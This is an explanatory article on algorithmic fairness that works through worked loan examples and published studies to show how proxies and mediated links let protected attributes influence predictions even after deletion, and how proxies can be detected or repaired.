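# Indirect links between a protected attribute and the label, and why simple bias mitigation can fail

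## What is an indirect link between a protected attribute and a label?

Banks, employers and courts use statistical models to help decide who gets a loan, an interview or parole. Developers train such a model on past records. Each record contains *features*, such as a person's income or length of credit history, and a *label*, the outcome the model should learn to predict, such as whether the person repaid. The finished model, or *predictor*, uses a new person's features to predict their label.

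A *protected attribute* is a characteristic on which law or ethics forbids discrimination, such as race, sex or age. Groups that differ in a protected attribute often differ in the label as well. Sometimes the attribute affects the label directly, as when a manager pays women less than men for the same work. Often the label instead depends on other features that are correlated with the attribute, which creates an *indirect link* between the two. Suppose one group has shorter credit histories on average, and people with short histories default more often whatever group they belong to. The two groups will then repay at different rates, even though group membership doesn't help a lender predict repayment once the lender knows a person's credit history. A model that receives credit history will reproduce the group difference even if it never receives the attribute.

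### How an attribute and a label come to be connected

Let A stand for the protected attribute, Y for the label, X for the features in general and Ŷ for the prediction. An arrow from one variable to another means that the first influences the second.

In a *direct link*, A → Y, the label Y depends on the protected attribute A even with every feature held fixed. In a *mediated link*, A → M → Y, the attribute influences a feature M, the *mediator*, which in turn influences the label. The attribute and the label can also share a *common cause* Z, which influences both without A affecting Y. For instance, the region where a family lives may shape both its religion and the schools open to its children. Religion and later income will then be correlated even if religion doesn't affect pay. *Fair Enough?* (2023), a survey of the limits of fairness requirements, distinguishes mediators from common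 causes by causal order, since mediators come after the attribute and common causes come before it.

All three can be present at once. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (Okanović, Hoefler and Plečko, 2026) uses salaries as an example. Sex may affect salary directly, or through education and employment. Sex may also be associated with age in the population, and age affects salary. The total gap between the groups splits exactly into a direct part, an indirect part and a "spurious" part, which is the usual name for the contribution of common causes. Causal researchers reserve "indirect effect" for the mediated part. In the broader statistical sense, both mediators and common causes produce indirect links, provided that the features record them. If a mediator isn't recorded, the dependence it creates looks direct in the data.

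Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, work through the arithmetic with a simplified model of graduate admissions at Berkeley, where men were 14 percentage points more likely to get in than women. Set A = 1 for men and D = 1 for applicants to science departments. The chance of applying to science is 0.5 + λA, and the chance of admission is 0.1 + αA + βD. Moving from women to men raises the share of science applicants by λ, and a science application raises the chance of admission by β. The mediated link therefore contributes λβ. The direct link contributes α, so the whole gap is

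P(Y=1 | A=1) − P(Y=1 | A=0) = α + λβ.

With α = 0, λ = 0.2 and β = 0.7, the gap is 14 points and comes entirely from the choice of department. Men and women who apply to the same department have the same chance of admission, 80% in science and 10% elsewhere. With α = 0.14 and β = 0, the gap is also 14 points, but every department admits 24% of its male applicants and 10% of its female ones. A lawyer or an auditor cannot distinguish these two universities from the overall gap alone.

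The product λβ matters for everything that follows. A mediated link needs both of its arrows, and it vanishes if either coefficient is zero.

*Full mediation* is the case with no direct link at all. Formally, Y is independent of A given M: for every value m of the mediator,

P(Y=1 | M=m, A=0) = P(Y=1 | M=m, A=1),

while Y and A remain dependent overall. Once one knows M, the attribute adds nothing. This condition concerns frequencies and leaves the direction of the arrows open. Kamishima, Akaho and colleagues (2012), in *Fairness-Aware Classifier with Prejudice Remover Regularizer*, give a small example in which a single feature drives both variables, Y = X + noise and A = X + separate noise. Here X is a common cause, yet Y is independent of A given X, exactly as under full mediation. Calling a feature a mediator is thus a causal claim that goes beyond the independence itself, and whether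 the mediator is a legitimate ground for a decision is a further question again.

### The loan example

A small invented case makes the consequences easy to compute. A bank has applicants from two groups of equal size. In group 0, 80% have a long credit history (M = 1); in group 1, 40% do. Of the applicants with a long history 75% repay, and of those without one 25% repay, in both groups alike. Credit history therefore fully mediates the link between group and repayment. Per 1,000 applicants in each group, the figures are:

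| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Long history | 800 | 400 |
| Long history and repay | 600 | 300 |
| Short history | 200 | 600 |
| Short history and repay | 50 | 150 |
| All who repay | 650 (65%) | 450 (45%) |

The repayment rates are 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% and 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 0.25 = 45%. The 20-point gap is again the product of the differences along the two arrows. The share of people with a long history differs by 40 points between the groups, and the repayment rate differs by 50 points between people with and without a long history.

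A bank that wants to make as many correct decisions as possible will lend if M = 1 and refuse otherwise. In group 0, this rule gives the correct decision for the 600 people with long histories who would repay and the 150 with short histories who would not. In group 1, the corresponding numbers are 300 and 450. The rule is therefore correct for 750 out of 1,000 people, or 75%, in each group. No rule based on credit history does better, and knowing an applicant's group would not help the bank, because the group adds no information about repayment once the history is known.

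The bank nevertheless lends to 80% of group 0 and 40% of group 1. The lending gap is twice the repayment gap. A yes-or-no rule treats a 75% chance of repayment as 100% and a 25% chance as 0%, which widens the difference between the groups.

### Three measures of fairness

Is the rule fair? Researchers have proposed many measures, and three of them recur throughout the debate on indirect links.

*Demographic parity* requires equal rates of favourable predictions across groups: P(Ŷ=1 | A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | A=1). Under the bank's rule, these rates differ by 40 percentage points. The measure does not use the label. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) consider it most useful where trustworthy labels are hard to get and a positive outcome is desirable, as in hiring and credit.

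*Equal opportunity* requires equal true positive rates. Among people whose true label is favourable, each group should receive favourable predictions equally often: P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=0) = P(Ŷ=1 | Y=1, A=1). In the loan example, these are the people who would repay. The bank lends to 600 of the 650 in group 0 (92%) and 300 of the 450 in group 1 (67%). It refuses the rest because they have short histories, and reliable people with short histories are more common in group 1.

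*Calibration by group* applies to models that return a probability, or score. It requires a score to mean the same thing in each group, so about 75% of the people who score 75% in each group should have the favourable label. A model that scores long histories at 75% and short ones at 25% is perfectly calibrated in both groups.

The same rule is thus equally accurate and equally calibrated for both groups but fails the other two tests by a wide margin, even though the training worked correctly and the records contain no errors. A bank that reports only accuracy and calibration will miss these failures.

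### When a correlated feature matters

A *proxy* is a feature, or a set of features, that can be used to infer the protected attribute wholly or in part. Researchers often measure a proxy's strength by AUC, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect prediction. AUC is the chance that a score based on the features ranks a random member of one group above a random member of the other, with ties counting half. In the loan example, credit history alone gives an AUC of 0.70, because the member of group 0 has the longer history in 48% of pairs and the two tie in 44%.

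A strong proxy for a protected attribute produces a disparity only if the model also uses the feature to predict the label. *What is Proxy Discrimination?* (Tschantz, 2022) distinguishes a feature's capacity to reveal the attribute from a model's actual use of that capacity. For example, "Zip code is a proxy for race in lending" describes a capacity. The claim that a particular credit model uses zip code as a proxy for race is about that model, so it needs different evidence.

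A protected attribute can be easy to detect in an image even when it is of little help in predicting the label. In experiments on chest X-rays by Ceccon and colleagues, a network could identify a patient's sex almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.998. Yet a model they trained to detect disease from the same images had an equal-opportunity gap of only 0.01. Disease was about as common in the men's images as in the women's (41% and 40%), so recognising sex did little to help predict it.

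The researchers then relabelled some of the diseased women in the training data as healthy and tested the models on the true labels. Sex now predicted the training label, and the model could easily use the images to exploit this. The gap rose to 0.09 when they flipped a fifth of the women's positive labels, and to 0.48 when they flipped all of them. In employment data where the features revealed ethnicity only weakly (AUC 0.68), the same treatment moved the gap from 0.05 to 0.09, which was within the noise of the experiment. In a dataset on violent crime, the features revealed ethnicity nearly as well as the X-rays revealed sex, but the groups' labels already differed sharply, and the gap was 0.33 before any labels were flipped.

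These results fit the product λβ. In the X-rays, the attribute was strongly connected to the features, but the features had almost no connection to the label until the researchers created one. Measuring only how well the features predict the attribute leaves out the second half of the link, from the features to the label.

### From redlining to machine learning

The idea predates machine learning models. *Redlining* is named after the practice of drawing red lines on a map around neighbourhoods where many minority residents lived, so that lenders could avoid lending there. A lender could use such a map without asking any applicant's race. The law came to distinguish direct discrimination, in which a rule explicitly burdens a group, from indirect discrimination, in which a rule imposes the same burden without mentioning the group, intentionally or not.

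Pedreschi, Ruggieri and Turini (2008) brought the problem into computer science in *Discrimination-aware data mining*. They precisely defined redlining for rules that software extracts from databases, and showed that removing the discriminatory attributes is not enough to prevent discrimination when background knowledge is available.

Ruggieri, Pedreschi and Turini give an example in *Data Mining for Discrimination Discovery*, the extended version of their work. Suppose a credit system puts 25% of all New Yorkers in the bad-credit class, but 95% of the residents of one neighbourhood. The database does not record race, but census data show that 80% of the neighbourhood's residents are black. Of every 100 residents, at most 5 are outside the bad-credit class. Even if all 5 were black, 75 of the 80 black residents would still be in it, or 94%, more than three and a half times the rate for the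 city.

By the same arithmetic, at least 15 of the 20 residents who are not black must also be in the bad class. The rule treats the whole neighbourhood harshly, and it burdens black New Yorkers because of who lives there. An investigator who compared black and white residents within the neighbourhood might find little difference, just as the bank in the loan example treats applicants with equal histories equally.

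Four years later, Kamishima and colleagues restated the distinctions in terms of probability, so that they apply to any model that outputs a probability. A model has *direct prejudice* if its output depends on the attribute even given the other features, and *indirect prejudice* if its output depends on the attribute at all. The bank's rule has indirect prejudice but not direct prejudice. They proposed measuring indirect prejudice by the mutual information between the output and the attribute, which is zero only if the two are independent.

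Their remaining category, *latent prejudice*, covers features that depend on the attribute while the outcome does not. In their example, a feature is the sum of two unrelated quantities, X₁, which drives the outcome, and X₂, which depends on the attribute. Kamishima and colleagues regard this dependence as harmless to the final decision, though it may breach some regulations. But it is harmless only if the model can isolate X₁. A model that receives only the sum cannot remove X₂, so its predictions will vary with the attribute even though the true outcomes do not.

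Ruggieri and colleagues listed three stages at which remedies can be applied. *Pre-processing* changes the training data before training. *In-processing* changes the training procedure, for instance by adding a penalty for unequal treatment of the groups. *Post-processing* corrects the trained model or its predictions.

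## Why does deleting the protected attribute not remove its influence?

The bank in the loan example never looks at an applicant's group, yet it lends to group 0 twice as often as to group 1. Researchers use the term *unawareness* for leaving the protected attribute out of a model's inputs and doing nothing else. Wang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics*, treat unawareness as a definition of fairness, under which a system is fair if it makes no explicit use of protected attributes. The bank is fair by this definition, despite the gap in its lending.

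Deletion can fail in two ways. If the features fully mediate the link between the attribute and the label, the attribute adds no information beyond them, and the model makes the same predictions without it. If the attribute also has a direct link to the label, deletion changes the model, but training then shifts part of the attribute's weight onto correlated features.

### When the attribute has nothing to add

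In the loan example, a model that receives both credit history and group scores long histories at 75% and short ones at 25% in both groups. If the bank deletes the group column, the two groups are pooled, and the scores become (600 + 300)/(800 + 400) = 75% for long histories and (50 + 150)/(200 + 600) = 25% for short ones. These are the same scores as before, so the bank makes the same decisions and the lending gap stays at 40 points.

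In practice the two models would differ slightly, because a model trained on a finite sample picks up chance differences between the groups. Deleting the attribute removes that noise, which may have favoured either group.

Some audits cannot detect this failure. *Fairway* (Chakraborty, Majumder and colleagues, 2020) describes *situation testing*, in which an auditor changes the protected attribute in a person's record and checks whether the prediction changes. A model that doesn't receive the attribute always passes, however large the gap between groups in its predictions. *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness* (2026) cites medical risk models whose developers had left out race. The models were still unfair because they relied on healthcare spending, which often reflected socioeconomic disparities.

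### When other features absorb a direct link

Now suppose the bank trains its model on past approvals instead of repayment, and the loan officers who made those decisions were biased against group 1. Among applicants with long histories, they approved 75% of group 0 and 55% of group 1. Among those with short histories, they approved 25% of group 0 and 5% of group 1. The label now has a direct link to the group, since being in group 1 lowers the chance of approval by 20 percentage points for applicants with the same length of history. With X = 1 for a long history and A = 1 for group 1, the chance of approval is 0.25 + 0.5X − 0.2A.

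What happens if the bank fits a model to these records without A? Žliobaitė and Custers (2016), in *Using sensitive personal data may be necessary for avoiding discrimination*, answer with a textbook result about omitted variables. Let the true relation be

Y = b₀ + bX + cA + e,

where e is noise unrelated to X and A. Ordinary least squares, the standard way to fit a line, gives X the slope Cov(X,Y)/Var(X), the covariance of X and Y divided by the variance of X. Putting the true relation in place of Y splits the covariance into four parts. The constant b₀ contributes nothing, because X cannot covary with a constant, and neither does the noise. The other two parts are b·Var(X) and c·Cov(X,A). Dividing by Var(X) gives

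slope on X = b + c·Cov(X,A)/Var(X).

The extra term vanishes only if there is no direct link (c = 0) or if the feature is uncorrelated with the attribute.

For the bank, b = 0.5 and c = −0.2. Of all applicants, 60% have long histories, 50% belong to group 1 and 20% do both, so Cov(X,A) = 0.2 − 0.6 × 0.5 = −0.1. The variance of X is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the slope is 0.5 + (−0.2)(−0.1)/0.24 = 0.583. The officers approved 820 of the 1,200 applicants with long histories (68.3%) and 80 of the 800 with short ones (10%), a difference of 58.3 points, which matches the slope.

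A long history is worth 50 points, but the model assigns it 58.3. Applicants with a long history get the extra 8.3 points for resembling group 0, which puts every applicant with a short history at a disadvantage, including those in group 0. If the bank had kept A while fitting the model, it would have estimated the correct value of 50. Žliobaitė and Custers conclude that developers need the attribute while they build a model, even if the finished model doesn't use it.

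Deleting A leaves one sixth of the officers' bias in place. With A, the average score is 65% in group 0 and 25% in group 1, a gap of 40 points. Without A, the averages are 56.7% and 33.3%, a gap of 23.3 points. Credit history at its correct weight accounts for 20 of those 23.3 points, so 3.3 points of the original 20-point penalty remain.

One sixth is also the squared correlation between credit history and group, and this is no coincidence. The feature absorbs a weight of c·Cov(X,A)/Var(X), and the groups' averages on that feature differ by Cov(X,A)/Var(A). The product of the two is c times the squared correlation. Write Δ for the difference in average X, and subtract group 0's average score from group 1's. Then

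gap with A = bΔ + c

gap without A = bΔ + cR²,

where R² is the share of the variation in A that a linear regression on the features can explain. The same formulas hold for several features, with bΔ summed over all of them. Deletion removes c(1 − R²) and leaves the indirect part, bΔ, exactly as it was.

These formulas describe the average scores of a linear model. Turning those scores into yes-or-no decisions can hide or magnify the change from removing A. If the bank approves everyone who scores above 50%, the models with and without A make identical decisions, since both approve all applicants with long histories and nobody else.

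### How weak proxies add up

R² can be high even when no single feature reveals much. Researchers call this *redundant encoding*, meaning that the other columns together encode the attribute. *Ignorance isn't bliss*, by Reid and O'Callaghan, gives the example of a job application. A candidate's degree subject, past employers, part-time work and hobbies may each predict gender poorly but can together predict it well.

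Weak clues to group membership add up quickly. If two groups are equal in size and each yes-or-no feature points to the right group 60% of the time, independently of the others within each group, a majority vote of 25 features is right about 85% of the time, and a vote of 100 about 98%. The R² for predicting the group from the features rises from 0.04 with one feature to 0.51 with 25 and 0.81 with 100. In a linear model, 4% of a direct penalty would therefore remain after the attribute was deleted if the model had one such feature, and 81% if it had a hundred. Real features overlap, so each new one usually adds less.

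Sometimes a single remaining column is enough to reveal the deleted attribute. *Adult*, a popular research dataset drawn from the 1994 US census, contains personal details and a label for whether each person earns more than $50,000 a year. One column gives the person's family relationship, with values that include "husband" and "wife". If a developer deletes sex but keeps this column, a model can still infer the sex of most married people.

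### Early experiments with deletion

Much of the early evidence comes from the Adult dataset. Kamishima and colleagues recount an experiment that Calders and Verwer published in 2010 on 16,281 of its records. About 30% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes, a gap of 19 percentage points. Calders and Verwer trained a naive Bayes classifier, a simple model that treats the features as separate pieces of evidence about the label. The gap in its predictions was 34 points when sex was included as a feature and 28 points when it was left out, still well above the gap in the data. Kamishima and colleagues attribute the widening to classifiers' tendency to simplify by discarding rare patterns, such as women with high incomes in these records.

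Kamiran and Calders (2011), in *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination*, repeated the comparison with decision trees on four datasets. They measured the demographic-parity gap, in percentage points:

| Dataset | With the attribute | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| German credit | 11.1 | 9.3 |
| US census income (Adult) | 16.5 | 16.7 |
| US communities and crime | 40.1 | 38.1 |
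| Dutch census, 2001 | 34.9 | 17.9 |

Deleting the attribute made little difference on three of the four datasets, and on Adult the gap grew slightly. Deletion halved the gap on the Dutch census, where the label was a prestigious occupation and the attribute was sex. Kamiran and Calders also point out that an employer cannot comply with Australia's Sex Discrimination Act simply by dropping the sex column, because the Act forbids less favourable treatment on the basis of characteristics that people of one sex generally share.

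In 2020, Chakraborty and colleagues deleted the protected attribute from the training and test data of five datasets, which covered income, reoffending, two kinds of credit and heart disease. Using logistic regression, they found "almost no change in bias metrics", though they give no figures. They first suspected correlated features, but after checking the correlations they blamed the labels, arguing that people or algorithms had classified some of the records unfairly.

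Biased labels and correlated features can both contribute to the protected attribute's influence. Biased labels create a direct link between the attribute and the label. A model trained without the attribute can still favour one group overall, but only through features that differ between the groups. Checking columns in pairs can miss some of these features, because many weak proxies can together predict the attribute even when each is only slightly correlated with it.

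In *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, a demonstration with the data-mining program Orange, Mervič (2023) again found that hiding sex in the Adult dataset barely changed a logistic regression's predictions. The other features predicted sex accurately, and sex ranked second from last in importance for predicting income. The low ranking doesn't show that sex hardly matters, because a column can rank low when other columns already contain the same information.

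None of these experiments can separate the two failures, because the change in the gap, c(1 − R²), is close to zero both when the direct link is weak and when the features predict the attribute almost perfectly. Separating them requires controlling the direct link.

### An experiment that controls the direct link

Ceccon and colleagues did this by flipping labels. They used seven datasets, including the chest X-rays described earlier. One of the other datasets had two protected attributes, so there were eight pairs of dataset and attribute. They trained every model without the protected attribute or any fairness correction. For each pair, they flipped none, 20%, 80% or all of the disadvantaged group's positive training labels. They tested on unaltered data and repeated each run ten times.

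Proxy strength is measured here by the AUC of a separate classifier trained to predict the protected attribute from the same features. The table gives the average equal-opportunity gap for logistic regression on the tabular data and for neural networks on the images.

| Dataset and attribute | Proxy strength | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | All flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chest X-rays, sex | 0.998 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.48 |
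| Adult, marital status | 0.99 | 0.36 | 0.43 | 0.63 |
| Violent crime, ethnicity | 0.98 | 0.33 | 0.39 | 0.67 |
| Adult, sex | 0.93 | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| Skin images, skin type | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.28 |
| German credit, age | 0.79 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.25 |
| Compas (reoffending), ethnicity | 0.69 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 0.15 |
| Folktables (employment), ethnicity | 0.68 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 |

When the data contained strong proxies, models trained without the protected attribute learned almost as much of the labels' bias as models trained with it. With all labels flipped on Adult, the model without the attribute correctly identified only 5% of high-income women, down from 53%. For men, the figure fell from 61% to 60%.

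The relation isn't perfectly regular, since marital status on Adult had stronger proxies than sex but its gap grew less. One reason is that the gap had less room to grow. The model identified 65% of married high earners throughout and, with all labels flipped, 2% of unmarried ones, which put the gap near its maximum.

Compas, a dataset of criminal defendants, is a more troubling exception. The favourable prediction is that a defendant will not reoffend. With all labels flipped, the model correctly cleared only 7% of the black defendants who did not reoffend, down from 68%. The proxies were too weak for the model to single out black defendants, so the rate for white defendants also fell, from 85% to 22%. The gap shrank slightly, but the model became much worse for both groups. A support vector classifier, another common type of model, cleared nobody in either group, which made the gap zero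 and would look perfect to an auditor who checked only that measure.

Comparisons between datasets have another weakness, because datasets differ in more than proxy strength. Only 11% of the people in Folktables belong to the disadvantaged group, so flipping their labels changes few records. That alone might explain the small effect.

Ceccon and colleagues avoided this problem by varying proxy strength within a dataset. They deleted the feature most correlated with the protected attribute, retrained both the model and the classifier that predicts the attribute, and repeated this until that classifier did no better than chance. In their plots for both Adult (with sex as the attribute) and Folktables, the gap rose less steeply with the share of flipped labels as the proxies weakened. The effect was larger on Adult, where the proxies were initially stronger. This experiment gives better evidence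 than the table does that proxies carry the bias, though each deletion also removes information about the label.

Removing only the feature most correlated with marital status from the original Adult data greatly reduced the gaps in both true positive rates and favourable predictions. The same step for ethnicity on the original Folktables data had almost no effect.

A related result bears on the advice to collect more data on disadvantaged groups. When 20% of the labels were flipped, most of the gaps were slightly smaller for models trained without any data from the disadvantaged group. A model cannot learn a penalty for a group that is missing from its training data. However, most of these differences were within the noise, and the effect was clearest for marital status on the Adult dataset.

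Flipping labels at random imitates prejudice only crudely. Kamiran and Calders, for example, assume that unfair decisions fall mostly on borderline cases, and a model might learn that pattern differently. The test labels were "unbiased" only in the sense that the researchers had left them untouched, so any historical bias remained. The study also covers only attributes with two groups. Unlike these researchers, most developers have no untouched labels to test against. Ceccon and colleagues warn that the damage can easily go unnoticed if the test labels contain the same bias as the training labels.

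### When deletion helps and when it harms

Deleting the protected attribute helps most when the direct link is large and the features reveal little about the group. Suppose the bank with the biased loan officers approves only applicants who score above 60%. With A, applicants from group 1 score at most 55%, so the bank approves none of them, while it approves 80% of group 0. Without A, everyone with a long history scores 68.3%, and the bank approves 40% of group 1, which is still half the rate for group 0.

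The Dutch census result looks like a case of this kind. This is a guess, because Kamiran and Calders did not measure how well the other columns predicted sex, but the fall from 34.9 to 17.9 points means the decision tree relied heavily on the sex column itself. *Algorithmic Tradeoffs in Fair Lending* (2025) likewise found that unawareness outperformed explicit fairness interventions on synthetic loan data. Weak proxies may explain this, and the paper cautions that real lending data may contain stronger ones.

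Deletion can also make matters worse. In the formula, this happens when c and bΔ have opposite signs, so the direct link partly offsets the indirect one. Reid and O'Callaghan built a synthetic hiring dataset in which women had less experience on average, but many were as suitable as men with more experience. A model given gender as an input learned to adjust for this by giving men a negative weight. Women made up about 34% of the applicants and 27% of those it selected.

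After Reid and O’Callaghan deleted gender, the model could no longer make the adjustment. Women's share of those selected fell to 17%, and accuracy fell from 77% to 74%. The model now selected less suitable men with longer careers ahead of suitable women.

Reid and O'Callaghan advise developers to check whether a change helps the disadvantaged group. This requires keeping a record of the attribute, even if the model never receives it. When Mervič hid sex from the Orange workflow, the program could no longer calculate its fairness scores.

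## Can the correlated features be deleted or repaired instead?

When other features carry the protected attribute's influence, a developer can remove the attribute along with every feature that is highly correlated with it. *Alternative Fairness and Accuracy Optimization in Criminal Justice* (2025) calls this *suppression*.

In the loan example, suppression means deleting credit history, which leaves the bank unable to tell applicants apart. Since 55% of all applicants repay, a bank that maximizes correct decisions now lends to everyone. The lending gap falls from 40 points to zero, but the share of correct decisions falls from 75% to 55%, and the share of loans that default rises from 25% to 45%. A bank that needs a 60% chance of repayment to break even will instead lend to nobody.

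Credit history is a mediator that carries the whole group difference and everything the bank knows about repayment, so deleting it removes both. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who warn that withholding such variables often removes criteria relevant to the decision. A developer therefore needs to know how much each feature reveals about the group, and whether a milder change than deletion would be enough.

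### How developers find proxies

Lenders often use trial and error to find which features to remove. In *The Fair Lending Model*, Black, Bogen and colleagues (2026) interviewed people who work on fair lending at regulated firms. Most reported using *drop-one analysis*, in which a firm removes one feature, retrains the model and checks whether the gap between groups shrinks. *A Rank Graduation metric for Algorithmic fairness* (2026) applies the same procedure to unequal errors, and cautions that the change does not measure a feature's causal effect. Drop-one analysis can also overlook a proxy that has a duplicate. If two columns reveal the group equally well, the model can use one when the other is removed, so each appears harmless when tested alone.

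A developer can instead measure how closely each feature is related to the attribute. Correlation suits numerical features whose relation to the attribute is roughly a straight line. *Mutual information*, which also works for categories, measures how much knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. In *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination*, Weerts, Kelly-Lyth and colleagues (2024) calculated mutual information for the Adult dataset. The family relationship column had the highest score for sex (0.271), followed by marital status (0.112) and occupation (0.099).

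A score of 0.271 looks low for a column whose values include "husband" and "wife", partly because no column could score above about 0.64 for sex in these data. The other reason is that the score averages over all records, and husbands and wives make up only 45% of them. All but one of the 19,716 husbands are men and all but three of the 2,331 wives are women, but the column is much less informative about everyone else.

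Weerts and colleagues distinguish a *simple proxy*, a single feature such as relationship, from a *complex proxy*, a set of features that reveal the attribute together. Suppose a school admitted only boys until a certain year, then admitted girls too. Neither attendance nor age alone reveals a person's sex, but everyone who attended the school and is above a certain age is a man. *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions Made by AI Systems* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) gives an example from German credit data, in which no woman was both single and borrowing to buy a car. If a model's reasons for approving an applicant include both facts, those reasons can apply only to men.

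The classifiers that Ceccon and colleagues used to measure proxy strength can also detect complex proxies, because they use all the features at once. Chang, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Assumption-free Bias Mitigation*, predicted sex in Adult with 87% accuracy and race in a law-school dataset with 94%. Such figures should be compared with the accuracy of always guessing the largest group, which is 67% for sex in Adult because two thirds of the people in it are men. Chang and colleagues also warn against choosing proxies by intuition. An earlier method had assumed that the features related to sex in Adult were age, relationship and marital status, but this list did not match the weights in a linear model that Chang and colleagues trained to predict sex.

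How well must a classifier predict the group before there is reason to worry? Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, derived a threshold from the "80% rule", a US guideline under which one group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the other's. Suppose a model breaks the rule. If it selects a share β of the disadvantaged group, it must select at least 1.25β of the other. An auditor could then guess people's groups from the decisions alone, by assigning everyone selected to the advantaged group and everyone rejected to the disadvantaged one. Averaged over the two groups, the auditor's error rate would be at most

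[β + (1 − 1.25β)]/2 = 1/2 − β/8.

If no classifier can predict the group from the features this accurately, no model that uses those features and selects a share β of the disadvantaged group can break the rule. In the loan example, β is 0.4 and the error threshold is 45%. Credit history predicts the group with an average error of only 30%, so the data fail the test. Passing is harder to interpret, because a better classifier might predict the group more accurately than the auditor's did. Weerts and colleagues suggest testing with the same type of model that the developer plans to use.

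They also warn about chance findings. In the Adult dataset, all 23 people from Laos are listed as Asian or Pacific Islander, but 23 people are too few to support a general rule. The number of possible combinations grows so quickly with the number of features that some will seem to reveal the group by chance.

### Features that reveal the group only in places

A feature can be useless for identifying most people and still identify a few almost perfectly. Sharma (2026), in *Now You See Me Now You Don't*, simulated 10,000 records in which 20% of people belonged to the group of interest. In one feature, group membership rose steadily with the feature's value. In another, members were concentrated in one narrow band near the middle. The third was a yes-or-no feature in which "yes" was the revealing answer, and only 1% of people had it. Sharma designed the features so that the most revealing region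 of each was equally strong evidence of membership.

| Simulated feature | Correlation with group | AUC | Highest group share in any region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady rise | 0.57 | 0.91 | 0.81 |
| Narrow band | 0.02 | 0.52 | 0.78 |
| Rare value | 0.16 | 0.51 | 0.74 |

Correlation and AUC barely detect the narrow band, because members in the middle of the range are neither higher nor lower than other people on average. A decision tree could still isolate the band with two splits.

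To apply Sharma's test, the developer divides a numerical feature into regions, such as tenths of the records, or treats each category of a categorical feature as a region. The developer then calculates the group's share of each region and takes the highest, which marks the most revealing region. Small regions can have high shares by chance, so Sharma recommends using the lower end of a confidence interval instead of the raw share. The test flags the feature if the result reaches a threshold T.

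A fixed threshold would treat groups of different sizes unequally. Half the population needs much weaker evidence to reach a 95% share of a region than a group that makes up 3% of it. Sharma therefore fixes the strength of evidence, B, which is how many times likelier members are than non-members to fall in the region. By Bayes' rule, the odds that someone in the region is a member are B times the odds in the whole population. If the group's overall share, or base rate, is p, then

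T = Bp/(1 − p + Bp).

With B = 19 and p = 0.2, the overall odds are 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. Multiplying by 19 gives odds of 4.75, so T = 4.75/5.75 = 0.826. The same B gives a threshold of 0.95 for a group that makes up half the population and 0.37 for one that makes up 3%.

On the Adult dataset, with B = 19, the test flagged "husband" as a proxy for men and "wife" as a proxy for women. It also flagged birth in several countries, including the Philippines, China and Vietnam, as a proxy for the Asian and Pacific Islander group. Mutual information ranked "United States" above all of these countries for the same group because most people in the dataset were born there, although only 1% of those born there belong to the group.

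The test's result depends largely on the choice of B. In the loan example, group 1 makes up 75% of applicants with short histories, which corresponds to B = 3. A bank that sets B at 19 would accept credit history, even though it accounts for the entire lending gap. Sharma leaves the choice to each organisation and suggests using as reference points features that reviewers already accept, such as credit scores. This makes the test a poor guide to disparities in outcomes. It is better suited to *disparate treatment*, the US legal term for basing decisions on a protected attribute or a stand-in for it.

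### Adjusting a proxy instead of deleting it

Sharma proposes adjusting the flagged features instead of deleting them. A second model, the *adjuster*, calculates a correction from a person's other features and adds it to the flagged feature's value. Sharma trains the adjuster to reduce the highest group share in any region, with a penalty for large corrections. Training uses a smoothed version of the test because a small change in a value doesn't affect the original test's result unless it moves a person across a boundary. The adjuster needs the protected attribute only during training.

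In the synthetic data, the adjustment cut the highest group share by 35% to 72%, and every flagged feature then passed the test. Including a flagged feature that strongly predicted the label raised the final model's AUC by 0.042 to 0.051 compared with deleting it, and the adjusted versions kept 68% to 90% of that gain. For weak predictors, the gain was at most 0.012, and the adjusted versions kept 39% to 137% of it, a range that suggests mostly noise.

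Sharma also tested the method on Folktables income data from California, where low education was a proxy for the census category "some other race". Deleting education lowered AUC by about 0.010. One adjustment lowered the highest group share from 29% to 16%, close to the group's 12% share of the population, and kept 77% of the gain from including education. Adding enough random noise to reach a similar group share eliminated the gain. However, Sharma set B at 3 for this experiment, and education would not have counted as a proxy at 19, the value used in the synthetic tests.

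Sharma works for Upstart, a lending marketplace that funded the research and has applied for patents on some of the methods. The paper acknowledges that the method targets single features, so a combination of features can still reveal the group. This limitation is especially serious because the correction depends only on features that the final model also receives. A flexible model could learn the correction, subtract it and recover the original value, so the features together contain exactly as much information about the group as before. The experiments measured the adjusted feature and the model's AUC, but not the gap in predictions between groups.

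### Making features look the same in every group

Older repairs use the protected attribute to change the features directly. The simplest is *orthogonalisation*, or residualisation, which removes the part of each feature that a linear regression on the attribute can predict. *Fairness Constraints in High-Dimensional Generalized Linear Models* (2026) writes the regression as

X = μ + AB + U,

where μ is a baseline, B is now a set of regression coefficients and U is the remainder. The developer trains the model on U. With two groups, this amounts to subtracting each group's average from its members' values.

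In the loan example, credit history averages 0.8 in group 0 and 0.4 in group 1. After subtracting each group's average, a long history becomes 0.2 in group 0 and 0.6 in group 1, while a short one becomes −0.8 and −0.4. The repaired feature has no correlation with the group, but each value occurs in only one group, so a decision tree could use it to identify everyone's group.

A linear model does no better once the bank turns its scores into decisions. It scores applicants with long histories at 65% in group 0 and 85% in group 1, and those with short histories at 15% in group 0 and 35% in group 1. The average score is 55% in both groups, but if the bank approves everyone above 50%, it lends to the same people as before and the 40-point gap remains. *Generalizing Orthogonalization for Models with Non-Linearities* (2024) extends the approach to non-linear models.

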